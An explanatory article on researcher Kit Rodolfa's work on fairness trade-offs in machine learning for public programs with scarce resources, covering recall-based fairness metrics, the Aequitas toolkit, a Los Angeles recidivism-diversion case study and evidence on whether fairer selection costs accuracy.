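# Kit Rodolfa on fairness trade-offs in public-policy machine learning and the AI regulatory alignment problem

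## Who is Kit Rodolfa, and what problems does this work address?

Kit Rodolfa is a machine learning researcher at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds and tests data tools with government agencies. He studies how public bodies use predictions about people and, more recently, how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. In 2021 Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported that in several public programs, making a model's predictions fairer across groups barely reduced their accuracy. In 2023 Rodolfa and ten co-authors argued in a Stanford policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, that AI regulation has an alignment problem too. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The brief applied the term to rules, which can fail to address the harm they target or serve one goal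 at the expense of another.

The two claims belong to different literatures, but both start from an agency with less money, staff or technical skill than its task requires. This shortage forces a program to choose whom to help, and it may leave a regulator unable to carry out the rules that lawmakers give it.

### Career

Rodolfa trained in the natural sciences before moving into public policy. RegLab's *Kit Rodolfa*, a staff biography, lists degrees in physics and chemistry from Harvey Mudd College, an MPhil in chemistry from Cambridge, and a doctorate in stem cell biology and a master's in public policy from Harvard. In a RegLab interview on joining the lab, he said he took policy classes as an escape from laboratory work that felt far from any real-world use. He was surprised to find that an economics course used "the same math as those physics classes" under new names.

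Rodolfa interned in analytics at the Democratic National Committee, which led to a role on the analytics team of Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. He then directed digital analytics for the White House Office of Digital Strategy and was chief data scientist of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. He also led the first data science work at Devoted Health, which serves people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people.

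Rodolfa's fairness research grew out of his next job, in a data science and public policy group that Ghani led, first at the University of Chicago and then at Carnegie Mellon University. As a senior research scientist there, he worked on projects with public agencies and helped develop courses and run the Data Science for Social Good summer fellowship. During this period, the group built Aequitas, a bias-auditing toolkit, and worked on a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office.

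RegLab announced Rodolfa's arrival as research director in its *News* on April 25, 2023. RegLab (2024) introduced Elena Eneva as "a new Research Director" in October 2024, and by May 2026 the lab listed Rodolfa as its Principal Research Scientist. Stanford Impact Labs, one of RegLab's funders, still gave his older title in its profile *Kit Rodolfa* in August 2026, but RegLab's own staff page is probably more reliable.

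### RegLab and its work with agencies

According to RegLab's *About* page, the lab employs engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers, and works with federal departments, states, counties and cities. It sometimes builds tools for agencies and sometimes evaluates tools they already have. In the 2023 interview, Rodolfa said the lab starts with a partner's main difficulty and then looks for a method that fits, whereas a more conventional research group might start with a method and look for users. He also said that applied projects quickly reveal where academic methods fail in practice, and that those failures become research questions. The drawback he named is that this work takes time, because agencies have to trust the researchers first.

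The lab's best-known project shows how limited an agency's capacity can be. With economists at the US Treasury, RegLab researchers analyzed more than 148 million anonymized tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited only about half a percent. They found that the agency disproportionately audited Black taxpayers, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. The IRS later overhauled how it selects returns for audit. The study predates Rodolfa's arrival at the lab, and RegLab credits the finding to Hadi Elzayn and Evelyn Smith.

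More recent partnerships include a search tool that helps San Francisco's city attorney find redundant sections of the municipal code, an independent evaluation of California's AskCA digital assistant, and a tool to simplify enrollment in unemployment insurance in Colorado and Maryland. RegLab does not name Rodolfa in its announcements of these projects, so the projects are evidence of the lab's work and not specifically of his.

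Rodolfa co-wrote a study of fish farming in the French Mediterranean that addressed a lack of information about the farms. World statistics on fish farming rely on national surveys, which can depend on what producers choose to report. In *Remote sensing and computer vision for marine aquaculture*, Quaade, Vallebueno and colleagues (2024) developed a way to count the farms from above. They drew boxes around nearly 2,500 fish cages in Google Earth images and used these to adapt an existing object-detection model, YOLOv5. They then ran the model on aerial photographs of the whole French Mediterranean coast from 2000 to 2021. They discarded any detections on land, as well as isolated ones, because real cages sit in clusters.

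On images held back for testing, 91% of the cages the model flagged were real, and it found 73% of the cages that were there. Human reviewers then marked 4,010 cages by looking at only 3.6% of the imagery, with an estimated 275 more in the part they did not examine. The team's production estimates, based on the model's detections, mostly tracked the United Nations figures, but were 55% below them for 2000–2004, when the photographs were poor, and 82% above them for 2010–2012, perhaps because farms had left idle cages in the water. Rodolfa is the fourth of the paper's five authors, and Daniel Ho, RegLab's faculty director, is the last.

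A second paper concerns regulation directly, though not of AI. *Do mandatory minimum penalties and penalty relief work?* (Treves, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which has seven authors including Rodolfa, examines a 1999 California law that set a penalty of at least $3,000 for certain water pollution and reporting violations. For years the state barely enforced it. By 2007 more than 12,000 violations were waiting for action, and in 2008 the state water board began clearing the backlog. The researchers used that sudden push as a natural experiment. They weighted data from 33 other states to build a "synthetic" California that resembled the real one before 2008, then compared the two afterwards.

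They found no effect on how far public sewage plants exceeded their limits for three of the four kinds of pollutant. Pollution from the fourth, pathogens, seemed to fall, but the drop could well have been chance (p = 0.12). Late reporting, which is cheap to fix, dropped sharply among private companies. The most likely explanation is the small size of the penalty, as one plant operator told the researchers that "you can't do anything in wastewater for $3,000."

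The law also let small, poor communities spend their penalties on repairs. At the seven plants with usable data, this was associated with a 25.8-percentage-point reduction in pollution relative to the legal limits. The reduction was large, but it did not stay statistically significant when the team varied its method. The eligibility rules are more relevant to the fairness work. They did not mention race, yet the eligible communities were on average 59% non-Hispanic white, against 33% for the ineligible ones. Treves and colleagues then simulated giving the same number of people access by other criteria, such as risks to drinking water, and each alternative reached a more diverse population.

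Rodolfa has also taken part in the policy debate. Ho's publication list, *Other Writing*, includes two letters that he, Rodolfa and others wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, about its memorandum on how agencies should use AI.

### Ranking people when help is scarce

The fairness studies all involve programs that can serve only a small share of the people who might need them. Suppose a city office has money to help 60 tenants avoid eviction, and 1,000 tenants might need it. The office could take applicants in the order they arrive, which favors people who hear about the program early. It could hold a lottery, which gives everyone the same chance but spends most of the money on tenants who would have kept their homes without help. To reach the tenants who would otherwise be evicted, the office needs to rank applicants by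 their risk of eviction, using either a caseworker's judgment or a statistical model.

A model does this with a risk score, a number for each person that estimates how likely a particular outcome is. The model learns from past records where the outcome is already known. The outcome has to be specific, for instance "a court orders this tenant's eviction within the next twelve months". The choice of outcome matters because a model that predicts missed rent will put different people at the top of the list. A high score also doesn't directly measure whether help would work. For some tenants at very high risk, it may be too late for a rent payment to save the tenancy.

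The fish-farm model kept every detection above a fixed confidence level. An office with a fixed budget cannot do that, because a fixed level might select 12 tenants one year and 300 the next. It uses top-k selection instead, which sorts everyone by score and takes the k people with the highest predicted risk, where k is the number the program can serve (here, 60). The cut-off is the sixtieth person's score, so the model has to rank people correctly but doesn't have to get their exact probabilities right.

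Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tenants would be evicted without help. The base rate, the share of the population in which the outcome occurs, is then 10%. The tenants fall into two groups of equal size, and the model's top 60 turn out as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | All tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would be evicted without help | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Selected by the model | 40 | 20 | 60 |
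| Selected and would be evicted | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Precision is the share of those selected who turn out to have the predicted outcome, here 30 of 60, or 50%. A lottery would on average match the base rate and find about six such tenants. Precision is the measure of accuracy in the fairness studies. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all predictions that are right, would be a poor measure because a model that predicted no evictions would be right about 90% of these tenants and still be useless to the office.

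Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome who are selected. Here it is 30 of 100, or 30%. Even a perfect model could not get above 60%, because the office has the budget for only 60 places and 100 tenants need one.

For the population as a whole, the two measures are tied together:

recall = precision × k ÷ (number of people with the outcome)

In the example, overall recall is 0.5 × 60 ÷ 100 = 0.3. Because k and the number of people with the outcome are both fixed, overall recall rises in proportion to precision, so an office that cared only about totals would face no trade-off.

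Comparing the groups shows a disparity that the precision figures don't. The model is equally precise for both, so a tenant it selects is as likely to be a correct choice in Group B as in Group A. But it reaches 40% of the Group A tenants who would be evicted and only 20% of those in Group B. Recall disparity is one group's recall divided by the other's, here 20% ÷ 40% = 0.5, where 1 would mean parity. A Group B tenant who is about to lose a home therefore has half the chance of getting help that a similar Group A tenant has.

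To reach parity without losing accuracy, the office would need to make 15 correct choices in each group. It would have to take some places from Group A and offer them to Group B tenants whose scores fell just short of the cut-off. If the model is right about those Group B tenants as often as it was about the Group A tenants they replace, the total stays at 30 and accuracy doesn't fall. If it is right less often, some people who would have kept their homes lose them. The outcome depends on how well the model ranks people near the cut-off in each group, so it can't be determined from the definitions alone.

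## How can a program with scarce help choose and meet a fairness goal?

The eviction office compared its two groups by recall. It could also have compared them by precision, or by how often the model flagged tenants who were in no danger. When base rates differ between groups, an office generally can't equalize all three measures at once.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Both groups in the eviction example had a base rate of 10%. Suppose instead that 100 of the 500 tenants in Group A and 50 of the 500 in Group B would lose their homes without help, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that the model has 50% precision and 40% recall in both groups. It then selects 80 tenants in Group A, 40 of them correctly, and 40 tenants in Group B, 20 of them correctly.

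That looks fair until one counts the mistakes. In Group A the model wrongly selects 40 of the 400 tenants who would have kept their homes, or 10%. In Group B it wrongly selects 20 of 450, or 4.4%. This share is the false positive rate, and a tenant in no danger is more than twice as likely to get a wrong flag in Group A. The general relation is:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

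If recall and precision are the same in both groups, the base rate is the only term on the right-hand side that can differ, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The exceptions are models whose selections are all correct or all wrong.

In *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, a workshop for policy analysts, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) credit this result to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and teach it through the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *Bias and Fairness*, a notebook that reworks the same data, shows that among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.4% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The tool's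 maker replied, correctly, that its scores were about equally precise for both races. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with equal precision COMPAS could have equalized either the false positive rate or recall, but not both.

In *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, a 2022 talk on his work with Rodolfa and Lamba, Ghani said that practitioners often wrongly believe a fair model must satisfy every measure of bias. Someone has to decide which errors matter most.

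### The fairness tree

According to *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), data scientists and policymakers in early trials of the group's auditing toolkit both complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. To help with that choice, the team and a number of policymakers drew up the "fairness tree", a series of questions about the program that leads to a measure.

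An agency that cares only about who is on the list, regardless of need, can compare each group's share of the places. If it cares about errors, the tree branches on whether the action is punitive or assistive. A housing inspection that can end in a fine is punitive, and a wrong selection hurts the landlord, so the agency should compare false positives across groups. Rent support is assistive. A tenant who didn't need it loses little by getting it, but a tenant the agency misses may lose a home, so the agency should compare false negatives, the people in need whom it fails to select.

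The right fairness metric for an assistive program also depends on the program's scale. A program that can reach most people in need can compare false negative rates (1 minus recall) across groups, but this comparison fails for a very small program. Suppose a program reaches 0.8% of the people in need in one group and 0.4% in another. A person in need in the first group is twice as likely to get help, but the false negative rates are 99.2% and 99.6%, so their ratio is almost 1, which looks like parity. The ratio of recalls is 0.5, which shows the disparity. For a small assistive program, equal recall is therefore the more suitable goal.

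The answers can depend on who gives them. In the 2023 workshop, Ghani and colleagues asked participants to fill in a grid showing how getting or not getting the intervention affects people with and without a need. For diabetes screening, a needless test is more or less neutral for the patient but a waste of money for the administrator, so a patient would worry most about missed cases, while an administrator might worry more about false positives. Early-warning systems for police officers are harder to classify, because an officer may experience mandatory counseling as help or as punishment. When Saleiro and colleagues audited one, they compared both kinds of error. The workshop slides call the tree "a starting point" for a conversation between technical staff, policymakers and the people affected, which seems right. An agency using the tree has to state its values, which the tree can't supply.

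### Aequitas

Aequitas, the toolkit behind the tree, is free software for checking a model's errors group by group. It works as a Python library, from the command line, or through a website meant for people who don't program. The group released it in May 2018, and Rodolfa is one of the paper's eight authors.

The user supplies a table with one row per person. According to *Welcome to Aequitas*, documentation from the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) group, the table must include the model's score or decision and at least one attribute such as race, sex or age. Checking errors also requires the actual outcome for everyone in the population, including people the model did not select.

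Aequitas then counts the people in each group whom the model correctly selected, wrongly selected, correctly passed over and wrongly passed over. From these counts it calculates each group's false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates. The false discovery rate is the share of selected people who do not have the outcome (1 minus precision), and the false omission rate is the share of unselected people who do.

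Next it divides each group's rate by that of a reference group, which might be the largest group, a historically favored one or the one with the lowest rate. Finally, it checks whether the ratio is within a set tolerance. According to DSSG's *Understanding Output*, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes when the tolerance is 20%. This range follows the "80 percent rule" for judging disparate impact in US discrimination law.

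COMPAS shows how much the result depends on the measure. It fails on false positive rate, which is 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, but passes on false discovery rate, where the ratio is about 0.91. The report gives an overall verdict, then the groups for which the model failed, then the ratios and underlying rates. The verdict is "fair" only if the model passes every measure the user selected. When base rates differ a lot between groups, a user who selects every measure is almost certain to get "unfair", so the tree is worth using to choose measures before the audit.

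Saleiro and colleagues audited three real projects and concluded that the models were often biased, but usually much less so than the methods agencies already used. Their figures support this unevenly. In an HIV clinic, the team compared a model that predicted which patients would drop out of care with rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgment. The false omission rate was 10% for men and 6.4% for women under the rules, and 8.9% and 5.7% under the model. The model missed fewer people of both sexes, but the ratio between men and women stayed at about 1.56, so the disparity didn't shrink by the toolkit's own test. The disparity between white and Black patients did shrink, from a ratio of about 1.39 to 1.19.

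An audit also has limits that better software won't remove. It relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. It can't check groups that the data don't identify, and its rates are unreliable for very small groups (the COMPAS data include only 18 Native Americans). Once a program is running, outcomes become hard to interpret, because a tenant who keeps her home because of the rent payment looks the same in the data as one who never needed it. The audit also covers only the model's selections, so it would miss a program that chose people with perfect parity and then offered one group worse help.

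Finding a disparity does not fix it either, so *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) presents an extension that lets users train models with fairness in mind and compare the results. It includes 15 methods of three general types: some change the training data, some change what the model optimizes, and some adjust the scores afterwards. It also tunes each method's settings automatically and plots fairness against performance, so users can see which models offer the best combinations. Most of the paper's authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, or at the University of Porto. Ghani, at Carnegie Mellon, is a co-author, but Rodolfa is not.

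Rodolfa helped spread these methods mostly through teaching. He, Saleiro and Ghani wrote "Bias and Fairness", which Routledge lists as chapter 11 of the second edition of *Big Data and Social Science*. The chapter was entirely new, according to the book's preface, and the first edition had nothing on the subject. The University of Maryland has assigned the chapter's opening sections in a course unit on bias and ethics. The group also gave a hands-on tutorial at two large research conferences, KDD in 2020 and AAAI in 2021.

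### The Los Angeles City Attorney's program

The group made its most detailed attempt to choose and meet a fairness goal with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, which prosecutes misdemeanors. Some people come before the office repeatedly on minor charges. Because of heavy caseloads and badly linked records, prosecutors often didn't consider a person's earlier cases. The office set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion unit to offer such people social services in place of ordinary sentencing. Planning each person's services took time, and the unit had room for about 150 people.

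Rodolfa, Ghani and colleagues built a model to choose the 150, and published the case study in 2020. Of the 415,614 eligible people, 4.4%, or roughly 18,300, would return to the criminal justice system within six months. With only 150 places, the program could have reached just 0.8% of them even with a perfect model.

Within those limits the model worked well. Of the 150 people it ranked highest, 109 (73%) returned within six months, whereas a lottery would have picked about seven such people. In a later test on new data, 104 of the top 150 (69%) returned. The 2018 Aequitas paper describes a project in an unnamed large city with the same number of places, base rate and precision, which is almost certainly this one. Saleiro and colleagues also tested the city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had been in contact with the system, and found that its precision was 43%.

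Hispanic people were under-represented in the top 150 relative to the number who later returned. A simple count would not have revealed this, because they were the largest group on the list in the 2018 audit, at 41%.

That earlier audit used a different measure, the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. This measure is a poor guide for such a small program because nearly everyone is off the list, so each group's rate is close to its base rate whatever the model does. By the audit's figures, about 50 of roughly 90,000 Black people were on the list. If the city had given Black people all 150 places, their rate would have fallen only to about 5.5%. Recall changes with who gets the places, and the team was using it by 2020.

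### How to balance recall

The model's scores alone would not give equal recall, so the team adjusted the selection after training. The method gives each group its own score cut-off (whether US law allows this for race is a separate matter). It needs a past period for which the outcomes are known, and works as follows:

1. Score everyone in the past period with a model trained on still earlier data.
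2. Split the people into groups and sort each group from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down each group's list and work out, at every position, what the group's recall would be if selection stopped there.
4. Merge the lists, placing people in order of that running recall instead of their score.
5. Take the first k people from the merged list. The last person taken from each group marks its cut-off.
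6. Use those cut-offs to select people in the new period, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

The merged list raises recall at about the same pace in every group, so recall is about equal wherever the list stops. In the original eviction example, each group had 50 tenants who would lose their homes, and the office had 60 places. Suppose the fifteenth correct choice comes at position 27 in Group A and position 33 in Group B. Those positions add up to 60, so the office reaches 15 of these tenants in each group, the same total of 30 as before. If the model ranks Group B less well and its fifteenth correct choice comes at position 40, the office runs out of places before reaching 15 in both groups. It might reach 14 in each, so parity would reduce the total by two.

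The balance will be only approximate in the new period because the cut-offs come from past data. It will drift if the groups or the model's errors change.

### Equal recall or more for the group with greater need

The team took two possible goals to the city. The first is equal recall, which Ghani labels "equality": the program reaches the same share of each group's future returners. The second, which he labels "equity", makes recall proportional to each group's base rate, so a group whose members return twice as often gets twice the recall. The same procedure can meet the second goal by dividing each group's running recall by its base rate before merging the lists.

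The choice between equal and proportional recall matters if a city wants to reduce existing disparities. Suppose two groups of 100,000 people have 6,000 and 3,000 future returners, and the program can reach 900 of these returners and always prevents their return. With equal recall, it reaches 10% of the returners in each group. That leaves 5,400 and 2,700 people returning, so the first group's rate is still double the second's. With proportional recall, it reaches 12% of the first group's returners and 6% of the second's, leaving 5,280 and 2,820, and the ratio falls to about 1.87. But a future returner in the second group is then half as likely to get help as one in the first.

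The Los Angeles program would reach only about 0.6% of the people who returned, too few to change citywide disparities much under either goal. The choice of goal still affected who got a place, and the team presented the office with two options. The office could add places for the groups that the original list under-served, which would expand the program from 150 people to 218 in one version and 228 in another. Or it could keep 150 places and reallocate some of them, which would lower precision from 72.7% to 70.7%.

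The second option looks far less demanding. Precision of 70.7% means 106 correct choices instead of 109. That loss of three is smaller than the drop of five between the model's first test and its later one, so the office might not have noticed it. Expanding the program would have meant finding 68 or 78 more places, around half as many again. But expansion would have let everyone on the original list keep their place, an advantage the precision figures don't capture.

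According to Ghani's slides, equality and equity each lowered precision by the same two points, so neither was preferable on that measure. The remaining disagreement was over whether the program should treat people with the same need alike or narrow an existing gap. The team left that decision to policymakers. I think any other course would have been hard to defend, since a data scientist has no special authority to settle it.

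### Two weak points

The analysis assumes that selection benefits people. Because the unit offered services, the team treated the program as assistive and worried mainly about whom it would miss. But if staff at the prosecutor's office, which held the list, used it to watch people more closely or to press for harsher sentences, the program would become punitive, and the fairness tree would lead to a metric based on false positives instead. Equal recall would then mean that the office was equally thorough in finding people to punish in each group. Nothing in the model prevents that change of use, so the office's rules have to prevent it.

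The other weakness is the outcome measure, since a new arrest or case reflects what police and prosecutors did and is a poor proxy for crime. If two people commit the same offense, the one who lives on a heavily patrolled street is more likely to appear in the data. The team used these records both to train the model and to measure recall, so balancing recall equalizes the share of *recorded* returners that the program reaches. If police overlook much of the offending in one group, the people they overlook count as having no need, and recall will still appear balanced.

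How much harm this does depends again on the assumption that the program is assistive. If police arrest members of one group too readily, that group's base rate is inflated and its members get more offers of help, particularly under the proportional goal. That is an inefficient way to use 150 places, but much less worrying than giving the same people more punishment. There is also a case for predicting arrests on purpose, because being arrested again is one of the harms the unit wanted to prevent.

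It is unclear what became of the system. In written testimony to a US House committee in February 2020, Ghani (2020) still called the Los Angeles work "preliminary" and said that, with a tailored intervention strategy, it had "the potential to result in equitable criminal justice outcomes across racial groups". Neither the team nor the city appears to have published an evaluation of whether the people who got help returned less often. The tests show that the model could find people likely to come back, and that balancing its selections would have reduced accuracy only slightly. Only a trial of the program could show whether the services worked, and whether they worked equally well for each group.

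## Does making predictions fairer make them less accurate?

With equal recall, the Los Angeles program lost about three correct choices out of 109. Many researchers expected larger losses in other programs. They reasoned that if a model already makes the most accurate choices available, an extra requirement can only reduce its accuracy or leave it unchanged. This reasoning is sound, but an agency can't use it to predict how large the loss will be.

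### Four more programs

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) measured the loss of accuracy in four other settings in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. Three of the settings came from the group's work with governments. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a nonprofit website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies. For this setting, the researchers imagined a program that could advise 1,000 struggling projects in two months.

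| Program | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | New jail booking within 12 months | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
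| Advice to DonorsChoose projects | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The team treated all four programs as assistive and therefore compared groups by recall, which is debatable for housing inspections.

The researchers balanced recall as they had in Los Angeles. They used one cohort to choose a model and set the number of places for each group, then retrained the model on more recent data and applied those numbers to a later cohort. They carried over these numbers instead of cut-off scores because scores drift over time, and a fixed cut-off might select too many people. They repeated the test on five cohorts in El Salvador and on nine or ten in the other settings.

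Without adjustment, every program had a large disparity. In Johnson County, recall was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The adjustment removed most of the disparity in each setting, and precision stayed within one percentage point of the unadjusted model's. None of the differences in precision was statistically significant (p = 0.47 to 0.84).

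Those p-values don't establish that the two versions were equally accurate. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but with only five cohorts the test could easily miss a real loss. The team would have needed an equivalence test, in which researchers set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The small size of the observed differences is more persuasive. One point is five people out of 500 in Johnson County, or 100 students out of 10,000 in El Salvador. In an earlier experiment on a single Johnson County cohort, the adjustment changed precision by an average of only 0.06 points across all the models the team had trained, although individual models gained or lost more.

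### Why the loss can be so small

Rodolfa and colleagues suggested an explanation but did not test it. A program with few places selects only people with very high scores, and many of the people just below the cut-off will also turn out to need help. The program can therefore give some places to a different group without making many more mistakes.

Suppose a program has 30 places, and 100 people in Group A and 50 in Group B need help. Equalizing recall could then turn out in either of two ways:

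| | Places (A / B) | Correct choices (A / B) | Recall (A / B) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 25 / 5 | 20 / 4 | 20% / 8% | 80% |
| Equal recall, B ranked well | 20 / 10 | 16 / 8 | 16% / 16% | 80% |
| Equal recall, B ranked badly | 15 / 15 | 12 / 6 | 12% / 12% | 60% |

If four of the next five people in Group B need help, they are as good a choice as the five people in Group A whom they replace, and precision stays at 80%. If only two of the next ten need help, the program has to move ten places to equalize recall, and precision falls to 60%. In general:

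loss of precision = (places moved ÷ k) × (share correct among those removed − share correct among those added)

In the bad case this is 10 ÷ 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expected larger losses where a program has enough places to reach people far down its list, or where the data predict the outcome much less accurately for one group than for others.

### Where larger losses appear

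Later evidence supports only part of this explanation. In *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), Goethals, Delaney and colleagues measured how much precision was lost by making selections fairer on six standard datasets, including COMPAS, at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. In four of the six, the loss was largest at low selection rates, where it should have been smallest under the scarcity explanation. They "partially agree" with the 2021 study, because they found a negligible loss in very small programs only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was accurate enough.

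In at least two of the study's programs, the selection rate was well below the base rate. El Salvador's program selected about 3% of students, against a base rate of 25%, and San Jose's selected about 11% of properties, against a base rate of 43%. The result may therefore be right for these programs but not for every program with few places.

Scarcity alone also doesn't guarantee that the loss of accuracy will be small. Goethals and colleagues prove that equalizing recall can lower overall recall by at most the selection rate divided by the base rate. If a program selects 1% of a population in which 25% need help, its recall can't exceed 4%, so it can lose at most four percentage points. But scarcity doesn't limit the loss of precision in this way, because a program with very few places could in principle replace every correct choice with a wrong one.

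To see what affects the loss of accuracy from equalizing recall, Rodolfa and colleagues altered one dataset, on adult incomes, one property at a time. Adding random errors to the disadvantaged group's data increased the loss, as they had expected. Adding errors to everyone's data reduced it, because the model then did badly for both groups and the gap between them shrank. The loss was also smaller when the groups' base rates were closer together or the disadvantaged group was smaller.

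The choice of fairness measure matters too. Averaged over all selection rates, equal recall cost at most 1.4 points of precision in any of the six datasets, whereas selecting the same share of each group cost up to 6.9 points. (These averages hide higher peaks, because they include selection rates near 100%, where almost everyone gets a place under any rule.)

The 2021 study tested only recall, and its method works only if the agency knows each person's group. The results were less stable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Johnson County cohorts, and their recall relative to white people's varied much more from one cohort to the next than Black people's did. Rodolfa and colleagues left open whether an agency could balance recall by race and sex together, which would create even smaller groups.

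The claim was bolder in a Carnegie Mellon news release than in the paper. In the release, *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, Aupperlee (2021) quoted Rodolfa urging researchers to "stop accepting this assumption of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness". This is well supported as advice to measure the trade-off before assuming one. However, the paper presents its four programs as counterexamples, which are not enough to show that a trade-off is rare.

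### Other ways to reduce a disparity

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared group-specific thresholds with several other methods on the same four problems. They reported unadjusted disparities of 30% to 100%, well below the 250% in the earlier paper, so the exact size of the disparities is uncertain.

The simplest method is to remove the protected attribute, such as race, from the data. This helped somewhat with DonorsChoose and in El Salvador, made no difference in San Jose, and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair. Other variables often carry much of the same information, and knowing someone's group can help a model predict that group's outcomes.

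The team also tried six ways of resampling the training data, such as giving both groups equal numbers or equal base rates. Many of these helped with DonorsChoose and in El Salvador, but none produced fair results in San Jose or Johnson County. The researchers found no pattern that an agency could use to choose a method in advance.

Constrained training builds a fairness requirement into the learning process. The version they tested reduced disparities slightly in three settings and increased them in El Salvador. It works poorly for top-k selection because it equalizes errors at the model's own boundary between "yes" and "no", usually a probability of 50%. An agency with 500 places must set its cutoff at the 500th person, and the training does nothing to keep recall equal there. The limit of k places is also hard to build into the training, because standard optimization methods work best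 when small changes to a model have small, smooth effects, and a fixed number of places breaks that condition.

An agency could instead train many models and choose one that happens to be fair. This approach lost by far the most precision. With DonorsChoose it removed the disparity but cut precision nearly in half. In Johnson County a disparity of 1.27 remained even after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose no choice of model reduced the disparity. The same program can therefore have a large trade-off or almost none, depending on the method.

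Only methods with separate thresholds for each group worked consistently. These were the simple adjustment from the earlier study and a composite model, which uses the best model for each group and sets thresholds that equalize recall. Composites were no more accurate overall, and when the team combined them with a single threshold, they were no fairer than the original models, so the separate thresholds probably explain the improvement in fairness. Methods with separate thresholds also had an advantage in this comparison, because the team set the thresholds using the same measure it used to judge every method.

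Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a similar conclusion about thresholds in a much larger study. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census survey data, and found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested. They did not fix the number of people a model could select, and they required equal false positive rates as well as equal recall.

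Cruz and Hardt also explained why earlier papers had often ranked thresholds lower. Some compared methods built on models of different quality, or compared exact equality under one method with approximate equality under another. But Cruz and Hardt still describe a frontier along which more fairness means less accuracy. Their work is good evidence for using thresholds, but it does little to show whether the loss of accuracy is negligible.

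### Is equal recall the right goal?

Even an adjustment that barely reduces accuracy is worth making only if its goal is right, and some researchers think equal error rates are usually the wrong goal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that if people in one group tend to be at higher risk, error rates will differ between groups even when the model estimates each person's risk correctly. Forcing the rates to match can mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk. They generally prefer a single threshold, so that people with the same risk get the same treatment. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that common definitions of fairness typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal.

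The 2018 paper draws many of its examples from bail and lending, but the objection also applies when help is scarce. With separate thresholds, a person in Group A can miss out while someone in Group B with a lower score gets a place. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020), the Los Angeles case study, answers that other fairness methods do the same thing less visibly. If an agency chooses a fairer but less accurate model, someone the more accurate model would have selected still loses a place. This defends thresholds well against rival methods, but it doesn't answer critics who reject the goal of equal error rates.

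The precision results are a better reply. If precision barely changes, the people who gain places need help almost as often as those who lose them, even if their scores are lower. The adjustment is then close to breaking ties in favor of the under-served group. If precision falls from 80% to 60%, as in the bad case above, the critics' objection is much harder to dismiss.

A different criticism is that risk is the wrong basis for giving out help. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) argue that an agency should consider the effects of its decisions, because the people at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit from help. Their example is a program in Santa Clara County, California, that pays for public defender clients' rides to court. A natural plan is to fund the rides that prevent the most missed court dates per dollar.

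However, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. In a simulation with a budget of about $80,000, this plan spent $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The researchers want policymakers to state how much they value attendance and equal spending, then calculate the policy that best fits those values. This requires good estimates of who benefits from a ride, which an agency starting a new program won't have.

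### Can a US agency use separate thresholds?

Treating groups differently also raises a legal problem, especially for race. The Los Angeles authors discussed *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores. On one reading, the case might prohibit any adjustment of an algorithm's results by race. The authors pointed to other scholars who think the harm lay in taking back a benefit that people had already won, so an agency could still adjust a model for future decisions. On that view, an agency that sets its thresholds before anyone gets a place would face less legal risk.

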